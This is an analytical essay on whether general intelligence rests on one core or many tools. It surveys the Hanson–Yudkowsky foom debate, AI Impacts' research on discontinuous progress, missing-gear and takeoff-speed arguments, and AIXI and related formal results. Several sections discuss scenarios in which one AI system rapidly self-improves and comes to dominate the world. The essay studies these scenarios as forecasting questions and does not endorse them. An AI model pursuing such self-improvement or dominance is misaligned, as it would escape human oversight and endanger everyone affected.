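# Is general intelligence one core architecture or many accumulated tools?

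## The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including new ones. People have far more of it than any other animal, and artificial intelligence researchers have long hoped to build machines that have it too, but they have never agreed on what it consists of. On the one-core view, a few general insights or mechanisms account for most of it, so anyone who understood them could build a mind that learns the rest for itself. On the many-tools view, it is mostly a large stock of modest skills and pieces of knowledge that evolution, culture or engineers had to acquire one by one. The disagreement matters for forecasting because a single discovery might improve many abilities at once if there is a core, whereas progress should be broad and gradual if there are only many tools.

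The longest argument on the subject was between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson was an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In November and December 2008 they argued through several dozen posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. In June 2011 they debated for ninety minutes before an audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the 2011 debate.

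The dispute began over "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a very fast, local rise of one AI system to abilities far beyond everyone else's. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In his post "Setting the Stage", Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

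### Architecture and content

By December 2008 Hanson suspected that the whole disagreement was about how powerful architecture is in AI. His post "Wrapping Up" defines a system's content as its small modular features, and its architecture as its most important and least modular ones. A mind's architecture is the general design by which it learns and thinks, and its content is the particular knowledge, skills and methods it has accumulated. Hanson explained in a comment that content includes not just facts like "Paris is the capital of France" but anything within the architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well. This covers habits, strategies and a sense of which patterns are worth noticing.

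Yudkowsky stated his position, without much defence, in "What I Think, If Not Why". He wrote that intelligence is about being able to learn lots of things, which is different from knowing lots of things. He thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and architecture was mostly deep insights. His example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, from which a program can work out how evidence about one variable should change the probabilities of the others. This gives the program a way to look for cause and effect in any subject. At Jane Street he guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights of this size to build a working mind. He was certain the number was more than one and fewer than a thousand, and thought it was probably fewer than a hundred. He also thought a well-designed mind would need less data than a person does, so a small group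 of programmers, and later material online, could teach it everything it needed.

Hanson saw the human inheritance differently. In "Two Visions Of Heritage" he described it as innovations in cells and bodies, in minds, and in the habits of hunting, farming and industrial economies. He thought most of these innovations are modular content that has accumulated steadily inside architectures that change only occasionally. He granted that evolution is a clumsy designer, so substantial architectural improvements probably remain to be found. But he objected in "What Core Argument?" that this does not show how much architecture contributes to a mind relative to content, or how easily anyone could find many improvements quickly.

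Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that a mind starts with something built in, but they differed over how much. Hanson had called it fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky asked whether that didn't describe a growing baby. Hanson replied that a baby also has a great deal of genetically encoded information about which patterns to expect, and parents who direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky said that this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that his would start with substantially less built in.

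Hanson and Yudkowsky still differed greatly over what a mind is like. Hanson thought it was like New York, which is a good city because of thousands of little things. A planner could build a city in the desert with better-placed roads and pipes, but hardly anyone would move there. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, which has a function and a design that makes it go.

The terms "architecture" and "content" have a weakness that Hanson half admitted at Jane Street, when he said that an architecture made of a million little pieces is "kind of" content. If anything large and central counts as architecture and anything small counts as content, then "architecture comes in big pieces" is true by definition. How much of a mind's ability comes from the big pieces is still an empirical question.

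### What a local foom would need

A few days after the Jane Street debate, Hanson (2011) described in *Debating Yudkowsky* what would have to happen for one system to overtake the world.

1. Many insights into thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics, are still undiscovered. They are powerful, and each works only in a brain rebuilt around it, so ordinary people could not use them.
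2. AI research reaches a pivotal level, at which one team finds such an insight and builds an AI that embodies it.
3. That AI is now more efficient at finding further insights than all the other teams in the world together, even though those teams share their results.
4. It finds the next insight, rebuilds itself and carries on until it is fantastically good at thinking in general. (One insight of enormous power could do this in a single step.)
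5. Although it began with almost no knowledge, it learns so fast that after a few weeks it knows more than the rest of the world put together.

Hanson deliberately left hardware out of the account. Yudkowsky had emphasized that chips run at billions of cycles a second and neurons at a couple of hundred, and that a program can inspect and rewrite itself. But every competing team has chips and editable code, so neither gives one team a lead over the others. The account depends mostly on the third step. A team with a brilliant idea would ordinarily expect to beat its nearest rival, but in this step its machine has to beat everyone else's combined efforts.

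In 2008 Hanson had tried to quantify the chain of insights. He supposed twenty deep insights, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness and gave it just enough extra power to find the next. Together they would multiply its power by 2 to the 20th, or about a million. Hanson thought this was far too little, because he reckoned that a system going from unimportance to world domination would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in something like economic output, which takes about 66 doublings. Yudkowsky rejected that target. He expected some years of development up to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude from there to advanced nanotechnology, and more growth afterwards. Two to six orders of magnitude is roughly seven to twenty doublings, so Hanson's twenty insights would be enough for that stage. Both figures were rough guesses, and a fair part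 of the disagreement about how many insights a foom needs comes from the difference between them.

Hanson still thought fast growth was likely. In a later restatement that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably pass through a transition in the next few centuries and may then double every few months, instead of every fifteen years as it does now. He objected to the word "local". He pictured a large community of AI developers with real customers, who keep to common standards and share what they make. Their systems improve mainly by adding content, and the more content they have, the faster they can add to it. Such an industry could grow very fast without any member leaving the rest behind, because they all draw on the common pool, while the machine alone in a basement can draw only on its own improvements.

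How far one team can get ahead depends partly on the size of single advances. Suppose a hundred small improvements remain to be found, and each is equally likely to go to either of two teams. Each team will usually find between forty and sixty, so neither gets far ahead. If there is only one big improvement, one team gets all of it. Hanson made the same point at Jane Street, saying that a team may have thirty insights its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty that it lacks, and meanwhile all sixty are leaking out.

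Yudkowsky answered that the AI projects of the day did not look like parts of an economy. They wrote their own code and took little from one another beyond published ideas and software libraries, so they were more like species, which exchange genes only among themselves. He added that organisations willing to pay for secrecy can have it. Hanson thought this was a passing stage, since new technologies usually appear in many incompatible designs before their makers settle on a standard. His prediction has held up well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective posted on the forum LessWrong about fifteen years after the first debate, counts it as a clear win for Hanson, because AI developers converged on neural networks and largely on one type of network, and an improvement to that type now helps everyone who uses it. Several commenters replied that two separately trained language models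 still cannot easily pass each other what they have learned. This is a fair objection about learned content, but developers did come to share methods.

### Reasoning errors, science and recycled designs

In his 2011 summary, Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky six arguments that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered, and gave five of his own for thinking such insights rare. Yudkowsky cited the common factor in people's scores on different mental tests, human domination of chimpanzees, and the fact that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. Hanson cited economists' findings that most innovation comes in small pieces. He also argued that early humans, farming and industry each raised the rate of growth without any immediate leap in capacity. In AI, he said, the self-modifying program Eurisko stopped making progress for lack of knowledge, and most successes came from cheaper hardware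 and from combining many small contributions. The other arguments concern human error, the invention of science, and the habits of AI researchers.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of human error was the Wason selection task. Four cards show 4, 7, A and K, and each has a number on one side and a letter on the other. The subject must pick the cards needed to check the rule that a card with an even number on one side has a vowel on the other. The answer is the 4 and the K, since only an even number paired with a consonant would break the rule. Many people turn over the A, which cannot break the rule, and leave the K alone. Yudkowsky said that the brain fails at this task despite its billions of neurons, and that psychologists have catalogued a hundred other ways in which it reliably goes wrong. He concluded that human intelligence is far from the upper limit and that one could go well past it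 just by correcting the flaws. He thought that in scientific work alone, cutting out red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom would make the thinking at least a thousand times faster.

Hanson first replied that any mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that it isn't clear people's biases hurt them much in the choices they typically face. Cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable, but that wouldn't be a new insight into architecture. He also replied that seeing a flaw is not the same as knowing how to fix it. Someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy and have no idea how to make a car. This second reply seems right. Although people's errors are good evidence that better minds are possible, they do little to show that a few insights would produce one, because each malfunction might well need its own repair.

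In his argument from science, Yudkowsky held that Hanson had to show that there is no master trick for producing the content minds need, not only that they need it. There seem to be such tricks. One is learning by Bayesian updating, which means adjusting beliefs according to how well each of them predicted the evidence. (No computer can carry out the full calculation, so a real mind has to approximate it.) Another is the experimental method, which chemists and biologists did not need to invent separately. Once people had found the core idea, they developed specialised skills in one field after another, very quickly by the standards of earlier civilisations.

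Hanson answered that science required no change to anyone's brain. He said it needed enough people in enough contact with one another, and that others had probably tried similar things many times at too small a scale. He gave no instances, so the claim about earlier attempts is hard to assess. He is plainly right about brains, but that answers only half of the argument. By his own definition, the experimental method is content because people learn it, yet it speeds up the acquisition of almost all other content. A stock of tools can therefore include a few that are far more general than the rest. This partly supports the one-core view, but it is awkward for foom, because the experimental method needed a large community to work.

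Drawing on his own years in the field, Hanson reported that older AI researchers find new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of earlier ones under new names. He had seen the same few concepts recombined repeatedly, and too much effort spent designing systems that had too little content. Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from researchers' behaviour, because those aiming at general intelligence worked on architecture and shared little content. Hanson replied that these researchers were a small minority, and that academics avoid large shared projects because small changes to them are hard to publish.

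Yudkowsky was unimpressed by the lore of AI veterans. He told the Jane Street audience that many senior people in AI had become senior by failing to build it for the longest time. His more serious answer is in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", where he compares the field to alchemy. Alchemists memorised what acids do and thought their problem was merely difficult, but chemistry became much easier once somebody understood it. On this account, the field's long run without insight does not show that there is no insight to find.

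That answer protects the one-core view from the track record, but it also makes the record almost useless as evidence for either side. Hanson's observation that the same few concepts keep coming back also fits more than one conclusion. There may be little left to find in architecture, or those concepts may be most of what there is to find, and may have lacked only the right combination or a large enough computer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson here too, arguing that modern AI took off when researchers ran old methods on much faster hardware. One commenter objected that people in 2008 would have got a long way with the computers they had if they had known the design of today's language models.

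### Three questions in one debate

In a 2008 comment, Hanson doubted that powerful insights are common enough to rely on. Yudkowsky asked that they first discuss whether compact insights exist, and only then who would find them and how soon. They never quite managed to keep these questions separate. In their later debate at Jane Street, Yudkowsky still complained that Hanson shifted between denying that a far better mind was within reach and saying that the whole world would reach it together.

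The dispute involves three questions: how simple the core of intelligence is, how large single advances towards it are, and whether one team gets far ahead of the others. The one-core and many-tools views are answers to the first. The motion debated at Jane Street dealt only with the third. It was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. The audience backed Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it.

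A person can hold any mix of answers. A simple core does not guarantee large advances. Natural selection is a single, simple procedure, as Yudkowsky liked to point out, but it took billions of years of tiny steps to produce a brain. A small number of insights does not guarantee a simple machine, either. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives the example of rockets, which rest on a few principles but are very complicated. Large advances also need not give anyone a lead. Yudkowsky's standard of a deep insight came from a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which any rival could read.

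Hanson thought that the likeliest route to machine intelligence was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer. An emulation does nothing useful until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computing were cheap when emulation first worked, the first team could run a great many fast copies at once, and Hanson agreed that this came much closer to what Yudkowsky feared. Such a sudden advance could happen even if intelligence depends on a large stock of content, because the team would copy all of that content from a human brain without understanding any of it.

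## When a new insight makes measured progress jump

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI might develop. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above its past trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain.

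AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a record that had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 units in five years. At the earlier rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

A gain of a given size is therefore a bigger discontinuity in a field that has been moving slowly. The size of the discontinuity also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But earlier ships fit an accelerating curve better, and on that curve it was only 11 or 13 years ahead. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of anything, because going from no scooters to one, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress at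 the old rate.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, from the heights of buildings to deaths from syphilis. It reports that ten events clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of the extrapolation from past progress, and another five clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead. A further 48 events beat the extrapolation by at least ten years, but the trends were too short, noisy or inconsistent for this to be remarkable. The ten largest jumps include the Pyramid of Djoser, two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Two of the trends were in AI, chess ratings and image-recognition errors, and neither jumped by even ten years, though the image-recognition record covered only a couple of years.

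Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had a large, clear jump at some point, and on average a trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year. AI Impacts treats these rates as a loose upper bound because it had picked trends that looked likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, though even 8% may be too high.

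### The one-algorithm argument

A low base rate of jumps in progress would matter less if intelligence were an unusual kind of invention, and the one-core view gives a reason to think it is. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. People may find a simple technology in a few steps, or even one. If the technology is also valuable, each step should be a huge advance on some measure people care about.

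There are several reasons to suspect that intelligence depends on one core algorithm. Evolution seems to have found it fairly quickly. The mental moves a person needs to play the board game Go might be nearly all the moves needed for a large class of intellectual work. Or deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may already be the algorithm and need only hardware and some adjustment. In that case, no discovery is left to cause a jump, and progress would ordinarily follow the supply of computing power.

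AI Impacts found the argument weak. It replied that society has invented many simple things before, but large jumps have been rare. Anyone who thinks society has never invented anything so simple needs a stronger reason to believe that intelligence is that simple.

The strength of this reply depends on how common simple inventions are. Suppose one invention in a hundred causes a large jump. If one invention in ten is as simple as intelligence is supposed to be, then at most a tenth of these simple inventions caused large jumps, even if every such jump came from one of them. But if only one invention in two hundred is that simple, all of the simple ones may have caused large jumps, and the low base rate of jumps is no evidence against the argument.

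AI Impacts wrote that it would find the argument compelling if there were a strong reason to think intelligence particularly simple, even among inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps that earlier searches had missed. The searches had missed some jumps. The group had verified about five jumps of more than ten years' progress in 2018, and by 2020 it had fifteen clear ones. Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought. But the new cases did not clearly favour simple inventions. The eight trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy, although Grace noted that it would make intuitive sense for a trend to be smoother the more parts it depends on.

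### A hundred fields

Suppose there are 100 fields of ability, such as translation, chess and medical diagnosis, and the score in each rises by half a point a year. The average then also rises by half a point a year. A core insight that adds 10 points in every field would raise the average by 10 points, which is 20 years of progress at the usual rate.

Now suppose someone instead invents a tool that adds 10 points in two fields and nothing in the other 98. The average rises by 20/100, or 0.2 points. That is 0.4 years of progress, or about five months, a gain too small to notice in real data. But each of the two fields has made 20 years' worth of progress at once, just as it would have with the core insight.

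Someone who follows only one of those two fields cannot tell whether a jump came from the core or from a tool. So a leap in Go, such as AlphaGo Zero's in 2017, is compatible with both views. The views make different predictions about the other 98 fields, so simultaneous jumps across many fields are the evidence to look for.

Even when measured progress jumps in many fields at once, the cause may not be a single new insight. If a company builds fifty tools, each good for a different pair of fields, and releases them in one product, all hundred fields jump on the same day. A much larger computer could have the same effect if every field had been short of computing power. Knowing what the builders changed helps, but the best evidence comes from an experiment that adds the new insight to an old system and changes nothing else.

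In older technologies, narrow measures jumped more often than others. AI Impacts had 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the unclear ones. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7 each. But a broad measure can also start rising faster suddenly when one narrow trend overtakes it. If rockets climb a little higher every year, and their altitude grows faster than that of anything else, the overall altitude record will start rising faster when rockets take the lead, even though rockets' own progress hasn't suddenly changed.

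### Smooth cores and sudden tools

In the example of the hundred fields, the core insight arrived at full strength and the tool worked as soon as someone built it. If either assumption fails, a core can produce smooth progress and accumulated tools can produce a jump. Older technologies provide rough parallels for all four combinations: a core with a jump, a core with smooth progress, tools with a jump, and tools with smooth progress.

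| | Progress is smooth | Progress jumps |
|---|---|---|
| **One core** | The core works feebly at first, and people scale it up: lasers | The first working version is far ahead of everything before it: nuclear weapons |
| **Many tools** | Each tool adds a little: telecommunications | The tools count for little until the last one arrives: the first transatlantic flight |

All lasers depend on one physical effect, in which light passing through a material triggers the release of more light of the same kind. According to an AI Impacts post on first versions of inventions, Theodore Maiman won the race to build one because his competitors were pursuing more practical designs that were much harder to get right. First versions are usually minimal in this way. The intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year over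 the next 65 years, mostly through more and more intense lasers. A core AI method that barely worked at first, but improved with every larger computer, could similarly speed up progress without any single version being a great leap.

Explosive power jumped with the first nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used nuclear fission, an energy source no earlier explosive had used. Even this is not a pure case of one core, because the bomb also needed much separate engineering and a critical mass of material.

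Telecommunications is a good example of a field with many tools and smooth progress. One measure of its performance multiplies the amount of information a link can carry by the distance the link can carry it. Engineers replaced the underlying technology several times between 1840 and 2015, but the measure never jumped by as much as ten years' worth of progress.

Aeroplanes also improved gradually after 1903, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By the time Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, planes were fast enough to cross at about four times the speed of the record-holding liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships.

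The corresponding idea about AI is the missing-gear argument. It goes back to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, "Hard Takeoff", which suggested that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is in. *Missing gear for intelligence*, an entry in an online wiki, distinguishes a missing gear, which can be small, from a "secret sauce", which is a huge conceptual breakthrough. In the wiki's example, an AI with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, but at 35 it can automate some part of the work, and the first project to get there grows past all the others. Another entry, *Lumpiness*, points out that this is a problem for Hanson, because even if every insight is small, progress will jump if the insights do very little until enough of them are combined.

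Yudkowsky himself doubted that evolution could have worked quite like this, since it cannot build a machine without a gear that the machine was designed around. Engineers can build such a machine because their work doesn't have to do anything until it is finished.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, another of his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built by piling up layers of graphite and uranium. The reaction depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions each fission sets off. At a factor of 0.999, a thousand fissions will almost certainly have died out after ten thousand generations. At 1.001, they will have grown to 1,000 × 1.001^10,000, or about 22 million. A very small addition to the pile can make this difference, even if its design is no better than that of the layers below it.

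In *General Evolvable Brains*, Hanson suggests that our ancestors eventually collected enough hard-wired mental tools, or refined them well enough, to copy one another's behaviour reliably, which allowed cultural evolution to begin. A many-tools view can therefore include a threshold, although in Hanson's account crossing it made human abilities grow faster rather than jump suddenly.

The usual reply to arguments for a jump is that somebody will build a slightly worse version first. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that this slightly worse AI would already transform the world. He wrote that he did not yet understand the claim that understanding arrives suddenly, and was unsure there was anything in it. He responded more fully to the idea of a universality threshold, beyond which a system could go on learning more or less anything. He argued that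 developers try to make each system as useful as possible, so if universality is very useful, they will give up speed or money to get it early. Universality is then unlikely to be the last component added, and the first universal systems will be weak in other ways.

AI Impacts argues that progress can also jump because people spend more to reach a valuable threshold. Suppose that guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. But gunmakers would only spend this much if they knew where the threshold was, and *Missing gear for intelligence* asks whether AI Impacts has assumed that they would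 know. People can't spend the right amount on a missing gear if they don't know which gear it is.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the question three years later. Yudkowsky objected that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. He asked where the cryptocurrency was that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. This is a fair example of a nearly complete design that was worth almost nothing. However, few people were trying to build cryptocurrencies at the time, and Christiano's argument is about a field where many competitors are trying to make every version useful. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

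Differences in human talent may also be evidence for missing gears. *Missing gear for intelligence* quotes Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI. Dai argued that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have been very similar in architecture to a typical professor's, so a few design tweaks might bring a comparable gain in AI. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* replies that a dead brain can also closely resemble a live one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, but that did not mean it was about to pass a live one. Much of the variation between people may come from harmful mutations, and a small addition won't necessarily complete an unfinished AI just because a small fault can spoil a working brain.

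### How much the largest advances contribute

Hanson's main evidence is the size of individual advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he said that research on innovation finds many small advances and, once in a while, a few bigger ones. He recalled a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total improvement. He added that big insights usually need many small matching ones before they work, which smooths the overall pace of progress.

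"A few big advances and many small ones" describes very different situations. Suppose the smallest advance has size 1 and the chance of an advance being larger than x is 1/x^α. Then α sets how quickly large advances become rare.

If α is 2, doubling the size makes an advance four times rarer. The largest of 100 advances will typically be about 10 and the total about 200, so the largest contributes 5%. Among 10,000 advances, the largest will be about 100 and the total about 20,000, so the largest contributes 0.5%.

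If α is 1/2, an advance four times as large is only half as common. The largest of 100 advances will typically be about 10,000, and the total will on average be only about twice the largest. That ratio stays about the same as the list grows, because a longer list is also likely to contain a larger advance. The largest advance always keeps a substantial share of the total when α is below 1. If α is above 1, that share shrinks toward zero as advances accumulate, though very slowly when α is only just above 1.

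*Lumpiness* asks how Hanson can say that citations are not lumpy if they follow a power law, the kind of distribution in this example. Both can be true if the tail is thin enough. A few papers may have far more citations than the rest but still only a small share of the total, and Hanson says in his interview that this is the case for the most-cited papers.

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy, reasoning that bigger advances earn more of them. He relied on a finding published in the journal *Science* that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, the distributions for most disciplines follow the same curve. The curve is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. In a lognormal distribution, too, the largest item's share of the total shrinks toward zero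 as the number of items grows. Hanson argued that if machine learning advanced in exceptionally large lumps, its citations should be exceptionally unequal. He predicted that they were not, but had not yet measured them.

Hanson also saw that the test could fail if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. For example, one field might have advances of sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000. If the best paper in any field gets fifty citations, the second-best gets thirty, and so on down, the two fields have identical citation curves. He thought this would be surprising, and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields before accepting it.

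The worry that citations mismeasure the value of discoveries seems more serious than Hanson allowed. A later paper lists an earlier one only once among its references, however much it owes to it, so citations are a poor measure of very large differences in value. Papers also gain citations partly because they already have many, which could give every field a similar distribution of citations whatever the sizes of its discoveries. If so, the uniformity that impressed Hanson would be a reason to distrust the measure. By 2019 he granted that lumpiness might vary between fields in some more fundamental way that citations do not show. *Lumpiness* also asks whether a foom would need more lumpiness than usual.

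Records of performance are better evidence because they measure what an advance achieved. Large, clear jumps accounted for an average of 14% of the progress in the 38 trends AI Impacts studied. The figure for technology in general is probably lower, since the group was looking for jumps. This supports Hanson's view of how progress usually happens. But in the twelve trends that had such a jump, one or two advances accounted for an average of 38% of the progress.

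## Formal definitions of general intelligence

Whether AI progress could jump depends partly on how simple the core of intelligence is, if it has one. Mathematicians have an exact measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that does a job. Researchers have used it both to define intelligence and to ask how short a general learner could be. One of their definitions fits on a single line, but a short definition does not guarantee a short mechanism, or even a workable one. For example, "always make the move that leads to the best result you can force" defines perfect chess, but no computer can follow that rule from the opening position.

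### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
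- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the agent its next observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and a right guess earns the reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
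- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program runs on a fixed general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights build in Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. Legg and Hutter use the example of an IQ question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Without some preference for simple rules, 10 is no better an answer than 58. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments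 but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has almost no intelligence, because it receives reward in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. A simple program that only records which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Before each action it would have to do the following:

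1. Consider every environment in E.
2. Weight each one by its simplicity and by how well it predicted the history so far.
3. Work out the average future reward, over all these weighted environments, of every way of acting.
4. Take the first action of the best plan.

No computer can do this, because finding the shortest program that produces a given result requires knowing what all the shorter programs produce. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, calculating the expected rewards would be hopelessly slow. They offered AIXI as a theoretical ideal and regarded a practical test of universal intelligence as a separate project. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) later attempted such a test.

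A high score is also no evidence of how an agent works. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that a look-up table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score on a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for less. The table lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise up to some fixed turn. The objection to such a table is that nobody could build it, since 100 turns would require more than 10^30 entries even if each turn could bring only two different observations. But it is the most extreme form of the many-tools view, with a separate entry for each situation and no general method, and its score is almost perfect. Legg and Hutter had foreseen such tables and were content to call them intelligent, since they cared only about what an agent can do. That is a reasonable choice for a definition, but it means the definition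 cannot be used to decide between the one-core and many-tools views.

### How the reference machine changes the scores

The scores also depend on which computer is the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C. One agent is perfect in A and useless elsewhere, and another is perfect in B and C and useless in A. On one machine, the shortest programs for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. On a second machine, which uses a different programming language, they are 3, 1 and 2 bits long.

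| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Agent perfect in A | Agent perfect in B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First machine** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| **Second machine** | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

The specialist in A is more intelligent than its rival on the first machine but scores only a sixth as high on the second, even though neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weight that universal intelligence gives an environment, though it hardly matters for many other purposes. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a suitable translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. But because universal intelligence puts program length in an exponent, a translator of only ten bits can change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter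 acknowledged that switching machines can alter the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the machine was simple.

Leike and Hutter found that the choice of starting weights can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They constructed a "dogmatic prior", a set of starting weights that strongly favours one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With these weights, AIXI follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never discovers that departing would not have ended its rewards. For example, if the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, whereas tossing a coin would make it right about half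 the time.

An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum on another, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translator to a trusted machine only moves the problem to the choice of that machine, and it may not give much protection. If the dogmatic AIXI abandons its prescribed policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad machine can run the good machine's programs with just ten extra bits.

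A bad choice of machine does much less harm in pure prediction. An ideal predictor that only watches a sequence and guesses what comes next makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. An agent that acts sees only the consequences of the actions it chooses, so a bad starting assumption can keep it from taking the actions that would correct that assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI, for instance by having the agent pick an environment at random from those it considers plausible and act as if that one were real. This helps, but Leike and Hutter warn that one such agent would have to take actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful or dangerous.

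These results partly support Hanson's point about how much babies inherit, since even the ideal general agent needs suitable starting expectations. They do not show how much information those expectations contain, and a sensible set of starting weights might still have a short description.

### Legg's theorem on general predictors

AIXI is incomputable, and Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit on how general a short, computable predictor can be. In his setting, a predictor reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake, and it can use unlimited time and data. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg showed that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to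 n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof constructs a sequence on which any given predictor gets every bit wrong, by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the opposite of its guess. The program that generates this sequence is just the predictor with a brief instruction to flip its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 500 bits, so it cannot learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits.

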